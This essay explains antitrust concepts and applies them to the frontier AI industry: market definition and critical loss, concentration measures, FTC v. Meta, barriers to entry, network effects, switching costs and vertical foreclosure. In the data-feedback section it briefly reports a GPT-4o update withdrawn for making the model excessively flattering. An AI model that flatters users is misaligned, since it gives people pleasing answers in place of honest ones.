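# Core antitrust concepts and how they apply to the frontier AI industry

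## How antitrust defines a market and measures power, from chips to chatbots

Antitrust law, which Europeans usually call competition law, covers agreements between firms that restrict competition, the abuse of market power by a single firm, and mergers that would weaken competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements, Section 2 covers monopolisation, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, Article 102 covers abuse, and a separate regulation covers mergers, as the trade news site PYMNTS sets out. Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level for a sustained time. American lawyers call a high degree of it monopoly power, and EU lawyers call it dominance. Both US and EU law allow a firm to have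 this power but prohibit using it to shut out rivals.

AI reaches its users through a chain of layers called the AI stack. The bottom layer is accelerators, chips designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia sells most of them, AMD and Intel sell rival ones, and Google designs its own, the TPU. The largest cloud providers, or hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), rent out computers full of these chips, as do smaller specialists like CoreWeave. Publishers and websites such as News Corp and Reddit supply data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The top layer is applications, which include AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, and specialised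 tools such as Microsoft's GitHub Copilot for programmers.

### Drawing the boundary

A firm can have market power only in a particular market, so most cases start with a dispute about which products belong in it. The relevant market is the set of products and the geographic area within which firms effectively constrain one another. Almost every product substitutes for something else to some degree, so lawyers need a cutoff for which substitutes to include.

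Their usual method is the hypothetical monopolist test. *The 1982 Merger Guidelines And The Ascent Of The Hypothetical Monopolist Paradigm* recounts that the European Commission adopted it in 1997. An analyst begins with a narrow group of products and imagines that one firm sells all of them, while the terms of all other products stay the same. If the firm would profit from a small but lasting price rise, commonly 5% in American practice and 5 to 10% in the Commission's version, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the analyst adds the closest substitute and tries again, until the price rise would be profitable. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia uses the example of pencils. If a sole maker of pencils would lose too many sales to pens, then pencils and pens share a market, even if no customer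 gives up pencils altogether.

Economists call the fraction of sales a seller can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable the critical loss. Set the initial price and quantity at 1, and let m be the gross margin, the part of the price left after variable cost. A price rise of t increases the earnings on each remaining sale from m to m + t. If the seller loses a fraction L of its sales, its profit goes from m to (m + t)(1 − L), and the two are equal when L = t/(t + m). Suppose a firm earns a 60% margin selling access to its model through an API, the interface by which a customer's software calls the model. A 5% price rise becomes unprofitable if the firm loses more than 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, of its sales, and a 10% rise if it loses more than 14.3%.

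Courts have decided cases on critical losses this small. In *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, Harris describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, tried to stop a merger of the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, Missouri. The hospitals had margins of 58 to 66%, so their critical loss for a 5% price rise was 7 to 8%, and far more patients than that had another hospital within reach. The appeals court let the merger go ahead in 1999.

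A high margin can support a narrow market definition, even though it means that a small loss of sales is enough to make a price rise unprofitable. *A critical analysis of critical loss analysis* (O'Brien and Wickelgren, 2003) argues that firms which set their prices independently can have high margins only if their customers are not very sensitive to price. In the textbook model, an API firm with a 60% margin loses about 1.67% of its sales for each 1% it adds to its price (one divided by the margin), so a 5% rise would reduce its sales by roughly 8.3%. That is just over the critical loss of 7.7%, which is why the firm has not already raised its price. A hypothetical monopolist, though, would also own the rival APIs. If just one in thirteen of the departing customers switched to one of those, the monopolist's loss would fall to 7.7% and the price rise would break even.

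The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the FTC, follows this reasoning unless the firms show signs of coordinating prices. Harris does not accept it, because the textbook relation concerns the cost of one more unit, whereas critical loss uses average variable cost over a larger block of sales. Takeaway restaurants also have margins of roughly 80% in very competitive markets. This objection has some force for AI, because a developer must also recover the cost of training from its margin on use. A margin alone is weak evidence of the market's boundary, so one also needs to know where customers actually go.

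### From shares to power

Once the market is defined, a court can look for direct proof of power in prices above the competitive level, but such proof is rare. More often, a plaintiff shows that the firm has a dominant share protected by barriers to entry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia collected the American benchmarks: 33% is not enough, 60 to 64% is doubtful, and lower courts generally look for 70 to 80%. EU law sets a lower threshold, presuming dominance when a firm holds a 50% share over time. A falling share is weaker evidence of power than a steady one, and even a very high share means little where newcomers can enter easily and quickly.

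When reviewing mergers, the agencies also measure how concentrated the whole market is. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal-sized firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

A high profit margin does not by itself prove that a company has monopoly power. The FTC argued that Meta's profits showed such power, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the argument because high returns can also come from good management, booming demand or a risky investment that paid off. By the FTC's account, stiffer competition should have lowered Meta's projected returns as its apps grew more like TikTok, but they rose. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for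 the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That margin is consistent with a monopoly, but it could also be a reward for an early bet on AI.

A hypothetical example shows how much the market's boundary can affect measures of power. Three firms sell 100 accelerators in total, split 85, 10 and 5, so the HHI is 85² + 10² + 5², or 7,350. Two cloud firms also make 30 and 10 chips for their own use. If those count, the total is 140, the leader's share drops from 85% to 61%, and the HHI falls to about 4,260. The difference hardly matters for a merger, since both HHIs are far above 1,800. It could decide an American monopolisation case, because 85% is above the usual benchmarks and 61% is in the doubtful range.

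There is a case for counting in-house chips in the same market as Nvidia's, because every chip Google makes for its own data centres is one it does not buy from Nvidia, and Google can make more if Nvidia raises its price. But *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, notes that custom chips have very high upfront costs and that only the largest technology firms have deployed them in their AI services. A start-up cannot respond to a price rise by making its own chips. The U.S. Department of Justice allows a market to be defined around such captive customers if sellers can set different terms for them and they cannot avoid those terms by buying through someone else. It is doubtful that the second condition holds here, since a start-up can rent Google's chips through Google's cloud.

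Another mistake is the Cellophane fallacy, named after a case that the chemical company DuPont won in the US Supreme Court in 1956. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so testing a further 5% increase makes the alternatives look like close substitutes, even though few customers would have considered them at a competitive price. If Nvidia already charges a monopoly price, the hyperscalers' efforts to design their own chips are partly a result of its power, and an analyst who counts those chips as substitutes will understate that power. The US guidelines let the agencies start from a more competitive price when they examine whether a merging firm is dominant.

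### The tools on each layer

Nvidia's share of the accelerator market is hard to measure precisely. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a review for the think tank cep, puts it at 80 to 92% in 2025. The top of that range comes from a count of graphics cards for personal computers, a different product, and the estimate of 80 to 90% for training chips comes from an online trading platform. Nvidia clearly leads by a wide margin, but it is less clear whether it has 70% or 90% of a market that includes Google's TPUs, and that difference could decide a case in an American court.

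In the cloud layer, Küsters and Kullas give Amazon 30% of worldwide spending on infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of those shares sum to 1,469. If no other provider has more than 4%, the rest can add at most 148, so the HHI stays below 1,800. But the spending behind these shares, almost $99 billion in the quarter, includes ordinary storage and web hosting. A laboratory cannot train a large model on ordinary servers, so a sole owner of every accelerator for rent could very probably charge it 5% more. AI computing therefore looks like a market of its own. The three hyperscalers' shares of that market may differ from their shares of the whole cloud, because specialists like CoreWeave have a larger share of it. Geography can narrow the market further. A public body that must keep its records with a European provider can choose only among firms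 that together hold 15% of their local market.

Training data could be seen as many markets or none. OpenAI's contract with News Corp is reportedly worth over $250 million across five years, and Amazon's with the *New York Times* $20 to 25 million a year. No two archives are the same, which suggests a separate market for each, but a laboratory could probably drop any one of them with little harm to its model, which suggests that a single publisher could not sustain a 5% price increase. Laboratories also used much training text without any sale. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, at about $3,000 per work and $1.5 billion in total, set a price for books only after the company had used them. Synthetic data makes the market's boundary even harder to draw. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model largely on some 600,000 synthetic reasoning examples. An authority examining news licensing could still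 group the archives into what the U.S. Department of Justice calls a cluster market, a set of products that do not replace one another but are sold under similar conditions, such as different hospital treatments.

For foundation models, the dispute is whether open-weight models belong in the same market as the closed ones that firms sell through an API. Küsters and Kullas report that the performance gap between the two shrank from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks within a year, which supports a single market. They also cite Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Closed models accounted for 80% of use there at six times the average price of open ones, and users often chose them even where an open model was both cheaper and better. Customers who already pay six times as much are unlikely to switch over another 5%.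 This is fairly strong evidence for a market of closed models alone, but it is not conclusive. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's model use, and with a critical loss of 7.7%, a small minority of customers could make the price increase unprofitable by leaving.

Under American law, narrow markets can exist inside a broad one, and a merger is unlawful if it may substantially lessen competition in any of them. AI for programming could be one such narrow market. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated Anthropic's share at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%.

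The same problem arises with assistants and search engines. People now ask ChatGPT many questions that they once typed into Google, and the two compete for those questions. But few people ever asked a search engine to write a letter or repair a spreadsheet. Since October 2025, users have also been able to reach Booking.com, Spotify and other services inside ChatGPT, which makes it more like an app store. A market for "assistants" may therefore be several markets, one for each kind of task.

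### Free products and a market that moved

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, and a 5% price rise would leave that price at zero. The Commission revised its guidance on market definition in 2024 with free products in mind. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024), the Commission has no duty to use the price test, and for free products it has looked instead at a small but significant and lasting fall in quality. The American guidelines also allow the test to use any worsening of terms. For an assistant, this could mean slower answers, tighter limits on use, more advertising, or a weaker model under the same name, but there is no clear way to tell what would make an assistant exactly 5% worse.

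*FTC v. Meta* is the fullest attempt so far to apply the idea to free apps. The FTC sued in December 2020, and Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agency alleged that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had kept it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It defined this market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, namely Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube.

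The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, Meta's expert witness. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid a random group of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The group cut its use by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the same people's time. A ratio above 1 indicates a real substitute rather than just a popular app. Among those who cut their Instagram use, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, and Snapchat, supposedly Meta's closest rival, gained less than a third as much.

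This evidence falls short of a 5% test, because a payment that cuts use by two-thirds is a large shock. The judge conceded that no evidence directly measured whether slightly worsening the product would be profitable. But the evidence does rank the substitutes, and the ranking hurt the FTC's case. Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and 54% if YouTube was left out, which was still too little to show monopoly power.

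Timing also hurt the FTC. It sought an injunction under a statute that reaches only present or imminent violations, so it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. By then, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing posts from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers. The judge had not mentioned TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether the case could proceed. He acknowledged that social networking might have been a separate market when the FTC sued, or when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

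Researchers could apply List's method to assistants by paying people to use ChatGPT less and seeing whether they turn to Gemini, a search engine or a colleague. But the court's measure of market share, time spent, would not suit assistants as it does apps that make their money from advertising. A better assistant may finish the job sooner, and its share of time would then fall as it improved.

Even where customers do pay, rapidly falling prices make market power hard to measure. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures that Küsters and Kullas take from Stanford's AI Index. At that rate, a 5% overcharge equals about six days' delay in the decline. No customer would notice it, and a monopolist could do great harm while its prices kept falling. The US guidelines permit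 comparing prices with those expected under future conditions, but this requires a forecast of what AI would cost under competition. Estimates of the yearly price decline run from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance, so the forecast could support almost any conclusion.

### Are AI markets too fluid to delimit?

In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the US Justice Department, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody yet knows where the boundaries of AI markets lie. "AI" covers many products, some of which compete with human translators, analysts and ordinary software. A breakthrough can also quickly overturn market shares. They warn that an authority that defines markets too early and too narrowly will find market power where there is none and suppress useful conduct, such as the partnerships through which start-ups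 raise money.

The regulators they quote feared the opposite mistake. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, did not want to repeat the errors that had let a few firms dominate the web. Jonathan Kanter, then the Justice Department's head of antitrust, warned that AI's need for data and computing power favoured firms that were already dominant. Germany's chief competition enforcer, Andreas Mundt, expected AI to worsen every existing problem and to concentrate digital markets further, from chips to the services users see. These warnings are largely about inputs and existing giants, while the argument that the market is fluid is strongest for models and applications, so the two sides are partly discussing different parts of the industry.

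Events since then have partly supported Manne and colleagues' view of models. In March 2024, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and Küsters and Kullas described a market in which the winner would take most. By November 2025, GPT-4's dominance had largely gone. Anthropic's Claude led in programming, Google's Gemini was strong on images and long documents, and Küsters and Kullas wrote that their concerns about the model layer had significantly reduced.

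The point about human competitors is weaker than it sounds, because substitution can run in one direction only. Cheap machine translation limits what a translator can charge, but that does not mean translators limit the price of a model. A customer who pays a tiny fraction of a human fee will not go back to humans over a 5% price rise. Defining a market for models depends on whether customers would switch from models to humans.

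A market can be defined even if its leader keeps changing. The order of the top AI developers has changed repeatedly, but the group of firms at the top has changed much less. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing for the lead, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. If two of those three firms proposed to merge, an authority would not need to know whose model was ahead that month. It would not need an exact market boundary either, since the U.S. Department of Justice accepts direct evidence of substantial competition between the merging firms as a way to identify a market. Frequent changes of leader are therefore a poor reason to approve a merger. They are a good defence against a claim that one developer already has a monopoly in models, because the plaintiff would have to show that the developer held a very large share and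 kept it, and the record of the model layer so far makes that hard.

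## What keeps new firms out: scale, network effects and switching costs

A high market share means little where newcomers can enter easily, so antitrust cases often depend on barriers to entry. Economists have long disagreed about what a barrier is. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), counted any condition that lets established firms earn excess profits without attracting new rivals. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), counted only costs that newcomers must bear but established firms did not. An expensive factory can be a barrier in Bain's sense, but not in Stigler's if the established firm had to build one too.

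Most of the cost of training a frontier model is not a barrier to entry under Stigler's test, because a newcomer pays for the same chips, electricity and engineers that OpenAI and Google paid for. Under Bain's test, the cost would be a barrier if the leading developers earned excess profits for years and nobody entered, even though they had paid it themselves. New firms have entered, at least when their founders had access to billions. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 the company had built a data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and released a model close to the frontier.

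Training data comes closer to meeting Stigler's test, because the first developers copied much of the web before its owners objected. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari, Lee et al., 2024) examined the files in which websites tell crawlers what they may take. It found that within a year, sites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and over 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Licences also favour large firms, because the fee is usually a lump sum. Ten contracts like Amazon's with the *New York Times* would cost $200 million to $250 million a year, regardless of how many customers the buyer had.

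Still, the early developers did not get everything free. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors may well exceed what a newcomer would spend on books, since the judge in that case held that a developer may train on books it has bought and scanned. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites a forecast that developers will exhaust high-quality human text by 2028. That would constrain newcomers and established firms alike, though firms with many users could still train on their users' conversations.

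### Scale, sunk costs and natural monopoly

A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output grows. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $2 to serve each million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). If it sells 100 trillion tokens over the model's life, training adds $10 per million and the average cost is $12. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds only $1 and the average cost is $3. At a price of $4 per million, the larger seller makes a profit and the smaller one cannot recover the cost of training.

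The training bill is also a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover by leaving the market. A developer can resell its chips, but an outdated model is worth very little. Once two firms have each trained a model, either gains by selling at any price above $2, so a price war could leave both unable to recover their $1 billion. A newcomer that foresees this may stay out even if it would be just as efficient as the incumbent.

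An incumbent must pay for a new training run with each generation of models. If the larger seller's model becomes obsolete after half its expected life, the seller sells only 500 trillion tokens and its average cost rises to $4. Faster obsolescence raises every seller's costs, but it also shrinks the incumbent's head start, because last year's training run does not pay for the next one. Zhang and Zhang call this pressure the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place. In their simulation, a leader that stops investing loses nearly all its market share within three years. A real incumbent does keep some advantages from one generation to the next, such as its staff, code and revenue from existing customers.

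A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. In the example, one firm can supply 1,000 trillion tokens for $3 billion, while two firms that each train a model need $4 billion. The market meets this definition at any size, but as it grows, training a second model adds proportionally less to the total cost. At 10,000 trillion tokens, one firm needs $21 billion and two need $22 billion, and customers would probably accept the extra 5% to have a choice of suppliers.

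That conclusion depends on the training bill staying at $1 billion. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) showed that when firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market can lead them to spend more rather than make room for more firms. If training costs also grow tenfold, to $10 billion, one firm needs $30 billion and two need $40 billion between them, so the second firm again adds a third to the total. AI looks closer to Sutton's case. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

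Frontier models do not look like a natural monopoly today, since three firms are competing for the lead. The models also differ, so a customer who uses one for programming and another for images is buying two different products. But investors have funded several developers through years of losses. If that funding ended and developers had to pay for training from sales, some might merge or stop developing frontier models.

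### Network effects

A product has a direct network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others join, as a telephone network does. AI assistants have little of this effect, since ChatGPT gives a user much the same answer whether or not their friends use it. An indirect network effect works through other products, as when more users attract more developers, whose tools then attract more users.

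Nvidia's CUDA is the strongest example in AI. It is a set of programming tools, first released in 2007, for running general calculations on Nvidia's chips. Researchers have spent years writing and debugging software for it, and a buyer who switches to AMD's chips may have to adapt or replace that software. A similar effect protected Windows, because developers wrote programs for the system that most people used. Microsoft argued that this was not an entry barrier in Stigler's sense, because Microsoft also had to attract developers when it started. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), because Microsoft had not faced a dominant rival with as many users and programs as Windows later had.

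CUDA locks in the largest buyers much less than smaller ones. If adapting software to another chip costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion chip budget but all of a $20 million one. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's. PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, also runs on several makers' chips. The barrier therefore matters most to smaller customers and to chip makers that cannot find a very large customer to start with.

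App developers could create a similar effect around an assistant such as ChatGPT by building services that work only inside it. A shared standard has so far made this less likely. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A company can now build one connector and offer it to users of several assistants.

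### Does use make the model better?

Use can also yield data that improves the model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Economists call this data feedback, and businesspeople call it a flywheel. Zhang and Zhang built a mathematical model of it in a market with four developers. In their mathematical model, a developer's market share rises with its AI model's capability relative to its rivals'. Its stock of data grows in proportion to use and loses a fraction of its value each period as users' questions change. The more data it has, the faster its AI model's capability grows.

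Their condition for the market to tip to one firm is

(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂.

N is the number of developers, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. With θ at 2.5 and four equal firms, a 1% gain in capability raises a developer's share by about 1.9%. The term γ(1 − α), about 0.85, measures how much data contributes to capability. On the right, δ₂ is the extra rate at which a model loses value as it falls behind the leader, and it is set at 0.6. In the simulations, the market tips when η/μ passes about 1.5. A firm's 10% lead in data then grows until one firm has the whole market, whereas at lower ratios the lead fades.

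The formula does not support that threshold. In a steady state a developer gains as much data as it loses, so ηQ equals μD and the first term is always 1. The left side is then about 1.6, well above 0.6, so the market should tip at the same settings where the simulated market stays stable. Zhang and Zhang also treat δ₂ as a force that restores balance, although elsewhere they describe it as a "death spiral" for firms that fall behind. They assumed their baseline of 1.2 for η/μ rather than measuring it, and their robustness test varied it by only 20%, so it never exceeded 1.5. The model helps identify what matters, chiefly how much user data improves an AI model and how quickly that data goes stale, but a regulator cannot use it to judge how close the market is to tipping.

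Data feedback is probably weak in generative AI. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI in 2022, yet OpenAI launched the first hugely popular assistant. Most of a model's knowledge comes from text that developers collect without users, and developers increasingly train reasoning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A click on a search result shows a clear choice, but a conversation often gives no sign of whether the answer was right. Training on user approval can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

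The effect is stronger where users' actions show clearly what worked. Cursor, a programming tool, uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit and trains it on data about which suggestions users accept. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. As models take on longer jobs as agents, developers may collect more feedback of this kind, such as whether a program ran or a customer reversed a booking. Data feedback could therefore become a more serious barrier to entry than it was for chatbots.

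### The cost of leaving

A newcomer with a better product may still fail if customers find it expensive to switch. In cloud computing, the most visible switching cost is the fee for transferring data out. This fee can be tiny for a model developer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price in the United States, moving it would cost about $5,400. The fees matter more to a company that keeps its records in one cloud and wants to use AI tools in another, because it pays each time data moves between them.

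Discounts for committed spending can make it more expensive for a company to move even part of its work to a rival. Suppose a customer gets 10% off if it spends $100 million at list prices, so that it pays $90 million. If it moves a fifth of its work and loses the discount, it pays $80 million for the work that stays. To save the customer money, the rival must charge less than $10 million for work that would be $20 million at list prices, a discount of over 50%. A customer that had committed to only $70 million would keep its discount after moving the same amount of work, so the harm depends on how close the commitment comes to the customer's full needs.

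Technical lock-in is probably the most important of the three. A company that has built its software around one provider's databases, security settings and AI tools has to rewrite and retest much of that software before switching, and its engineers have to learn another system.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all of these in a cloud market investigation that ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The low switching rate alone is weak evidence that customers are locked in, since satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA concluded that transfer fees, technical obstacles and Microsoft's terms for using its software on rival clouds were harming competition. It did not reach that conclusion about committed-spending discounts. The inquiry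 recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets to investigate both companies, which could lead to rules specific to them.

The EU has been considering a similar step under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed duties on firms designated as gatekeepers. The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These thresholds suit a social network better than a cloud provider, which sells mostly to businesses. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a press release of 25 June, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure miss the thresholds but should be gatekeepers anyway. The Commission cited lock-in, high switching costs and investment that had outpaced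 competitors'. It also said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that the two providers seemed to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a final decision on whether to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials planned to designate both services that month, though the date could slip. On 30 November, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) still described the extra duties as something the Commission wanted to impose. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had not yet made the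 designation, though two unnamed sources expected it. If the Commission designates the services, the companies will have six months to comply.

Both companies object. As Stan reports, AWS argues that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment. AWS has a point about fees, because the Data Act bans charges for switching provider from 12 January 2027. But customers may still have to rewrite their software to switch, and the DMA's requirements to work with rival services could help more with that. Microsoft complained that the investigation had left out Google's cloud and its Gemini models, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). If customers now choose a cloud for its AI, rules for only two of the three hyperscalers could shift business to the third.

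Switching costs are lower for models and assistants, but they are rising. A business that uses a model through an API can often change supplier with a few lines of code, although it must retest its instructions on the new model. An assistant that remembers a person's projects and preferences is harder to replace. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning that improves a product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. Memory mainly improves an assistant for the individual user, so a newcomer is at a large disadvantage in attracting a rival's long-standing users but at none in attracting people who have never used an assistant. People can copy some of what one assistant has stored about them into another, and Anthropic offers a way to import memories, but they must still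 reconnect their email, calendar and other accounts and decide whether to trust a new company with them.

### What makes entry cheaper

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower avoid some of the leader's costs, which is the reverse of a barrier in Stigler's sense. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained this way copied a stronger model's style much better than its knowledge or abilities.

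Examples that include the reasoning steps transfer much more capability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model to train smaller open-weight models. One with only 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, though it started from a model already specialised in mathematics. Leading developers can limit this copying. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning rather than the full text. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps firms catch up much more than it helps them take the lead.

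Better training methods help followers too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years, even if chips did not improve. In 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But the leaders use the same methods to build stronger models. If their spending kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $1 billion to $5.8 billion over the same two years.

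Renting computing power reduces the money a newcomer must raise at the start. Renting 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs $43 million for 90 days, while buying them at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, not counting the building and electricity. The cost of the training run is still sunk, and renting leaves the newcomer dependent on cloud firms, some of which have invested in its rivals.

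Economists' views of the model layer have shifted as these forces became clearer. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (November 2024) described fierce competition among the leading developers, but warned that economies of scale and data feedback could still tip the market. Their later view better fits the two years since. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, came close to the frontier in January 2025, and the market has not tipped. But the three firms now competing for the lead were all already among the leaders in November 2024.

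## Vertical integration and foreclosure

A newcomer that can afford to train a model still needs chips, computing power and a way to reach users, and it may have to get them from competitors. Google, for example, designs accelerators, rents them out, trains Gemini on them and builds Gemini into its search engine and phones. Lawyers call owning successive layers of the supply chain vertical integration. It can lower prices, but it can also give a firm a reason to shut out rivals that depend on it, a practice called foreclosure.

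### One margin instead of two

Suppose one lab has a monopoly in models and another firm has a monopoly in the applications that run on them. Users buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and neither firm has any costs. If the lab charges w for each unit, the application firm maximizes its profit by charging a price halfway between w and 100, and it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The lab then earns w(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 50, so users pay 75 and buy 25 units.

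A single owner of both firms would charge 50 and sell 50 units. It would earn 2,500, compared with 1,250 for the separate lab and 625 for the separate application firm. Users and owners would both gain from the merger. Economists call the problem double marginalisation, because each separate firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

The gain disappears if many application firms compete, because competition keeps their prices close to the 50 they pay for the model. Separate firms can also get the lower price by contract, without merging. If the lab charged a flat fee of 1,800 and nothing per unit, the application firm would set its price at 50 and keep 700, and both would earn more than before. Contracts with large spending commitments work partly this way, because extra use costs customers nothing more until their spending reaches the commitment.

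### Why extend a monopoly?

Courts once assumed that a monopolist would try to extend its power into the next layer and earn a second monopoly profit there. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) recounts how Chicago school scholars, including Ward Bowman, Richard Posner and Robert Bork, attacked this idea from 1957 on. In the example, a lab that sells to competing application firms already charges 50 and earns 2,500, the most anyone can earn from these users, so taking over the applications would add nothing to its profit. If an outsider builds a better application, the lab can even profit from it by charging more for the model.

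The argument fails in at least three situations. First, a regulator, a contract or a fear of bad publicity may keep the monopolist from charging the full price for its first product, so it collects the rest in the next layer. Second, the outsider may sell to people who do not use the monopolist's product, and losing the monopolist's customers could leave the outsider too small to survive. Third, the outsider's product could grow into a threat to the monopoly. In the 1990s, Microsoft feared that Netscape's browser could become such a threat, because programs written for a browser might one day have run without Windows. Barnett, who is sceptical of most such theories, accepts this last one as coherent.

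The Chicago argument does not apply directly to AI labs because none has a monopoly in models. A lab with two close rivals cannot collect the whole profit through its API price, so it could gain by taking over applications. But the same rivals limit its power to shut anyone out.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Input foreclosure means that a supplier refuses to sell rivals something they need, or sells it on worse terms. Customer foreclosure means that a firm controlling many buyers, or a route to them, denies rival suppliers access to those buyers. Under its 2008 guidelines on mergers between firms at different levels of a supply chain, the European Commission assesses whether the merged firm would be able to foreclose rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether this would harm competition and consumers.

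A lab's incentive to cut off a rival application can depend on how many of the rival's users would switch to the lab's own. Suppose the lab earns $4 a month on each user of a rival application that runs on its model, and $20 on each user of its own application. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $4 on every one of the rival's users and gains $20 on each who switches. Cutting the rival off is profitable only if more than 20% of the rival's users switch.

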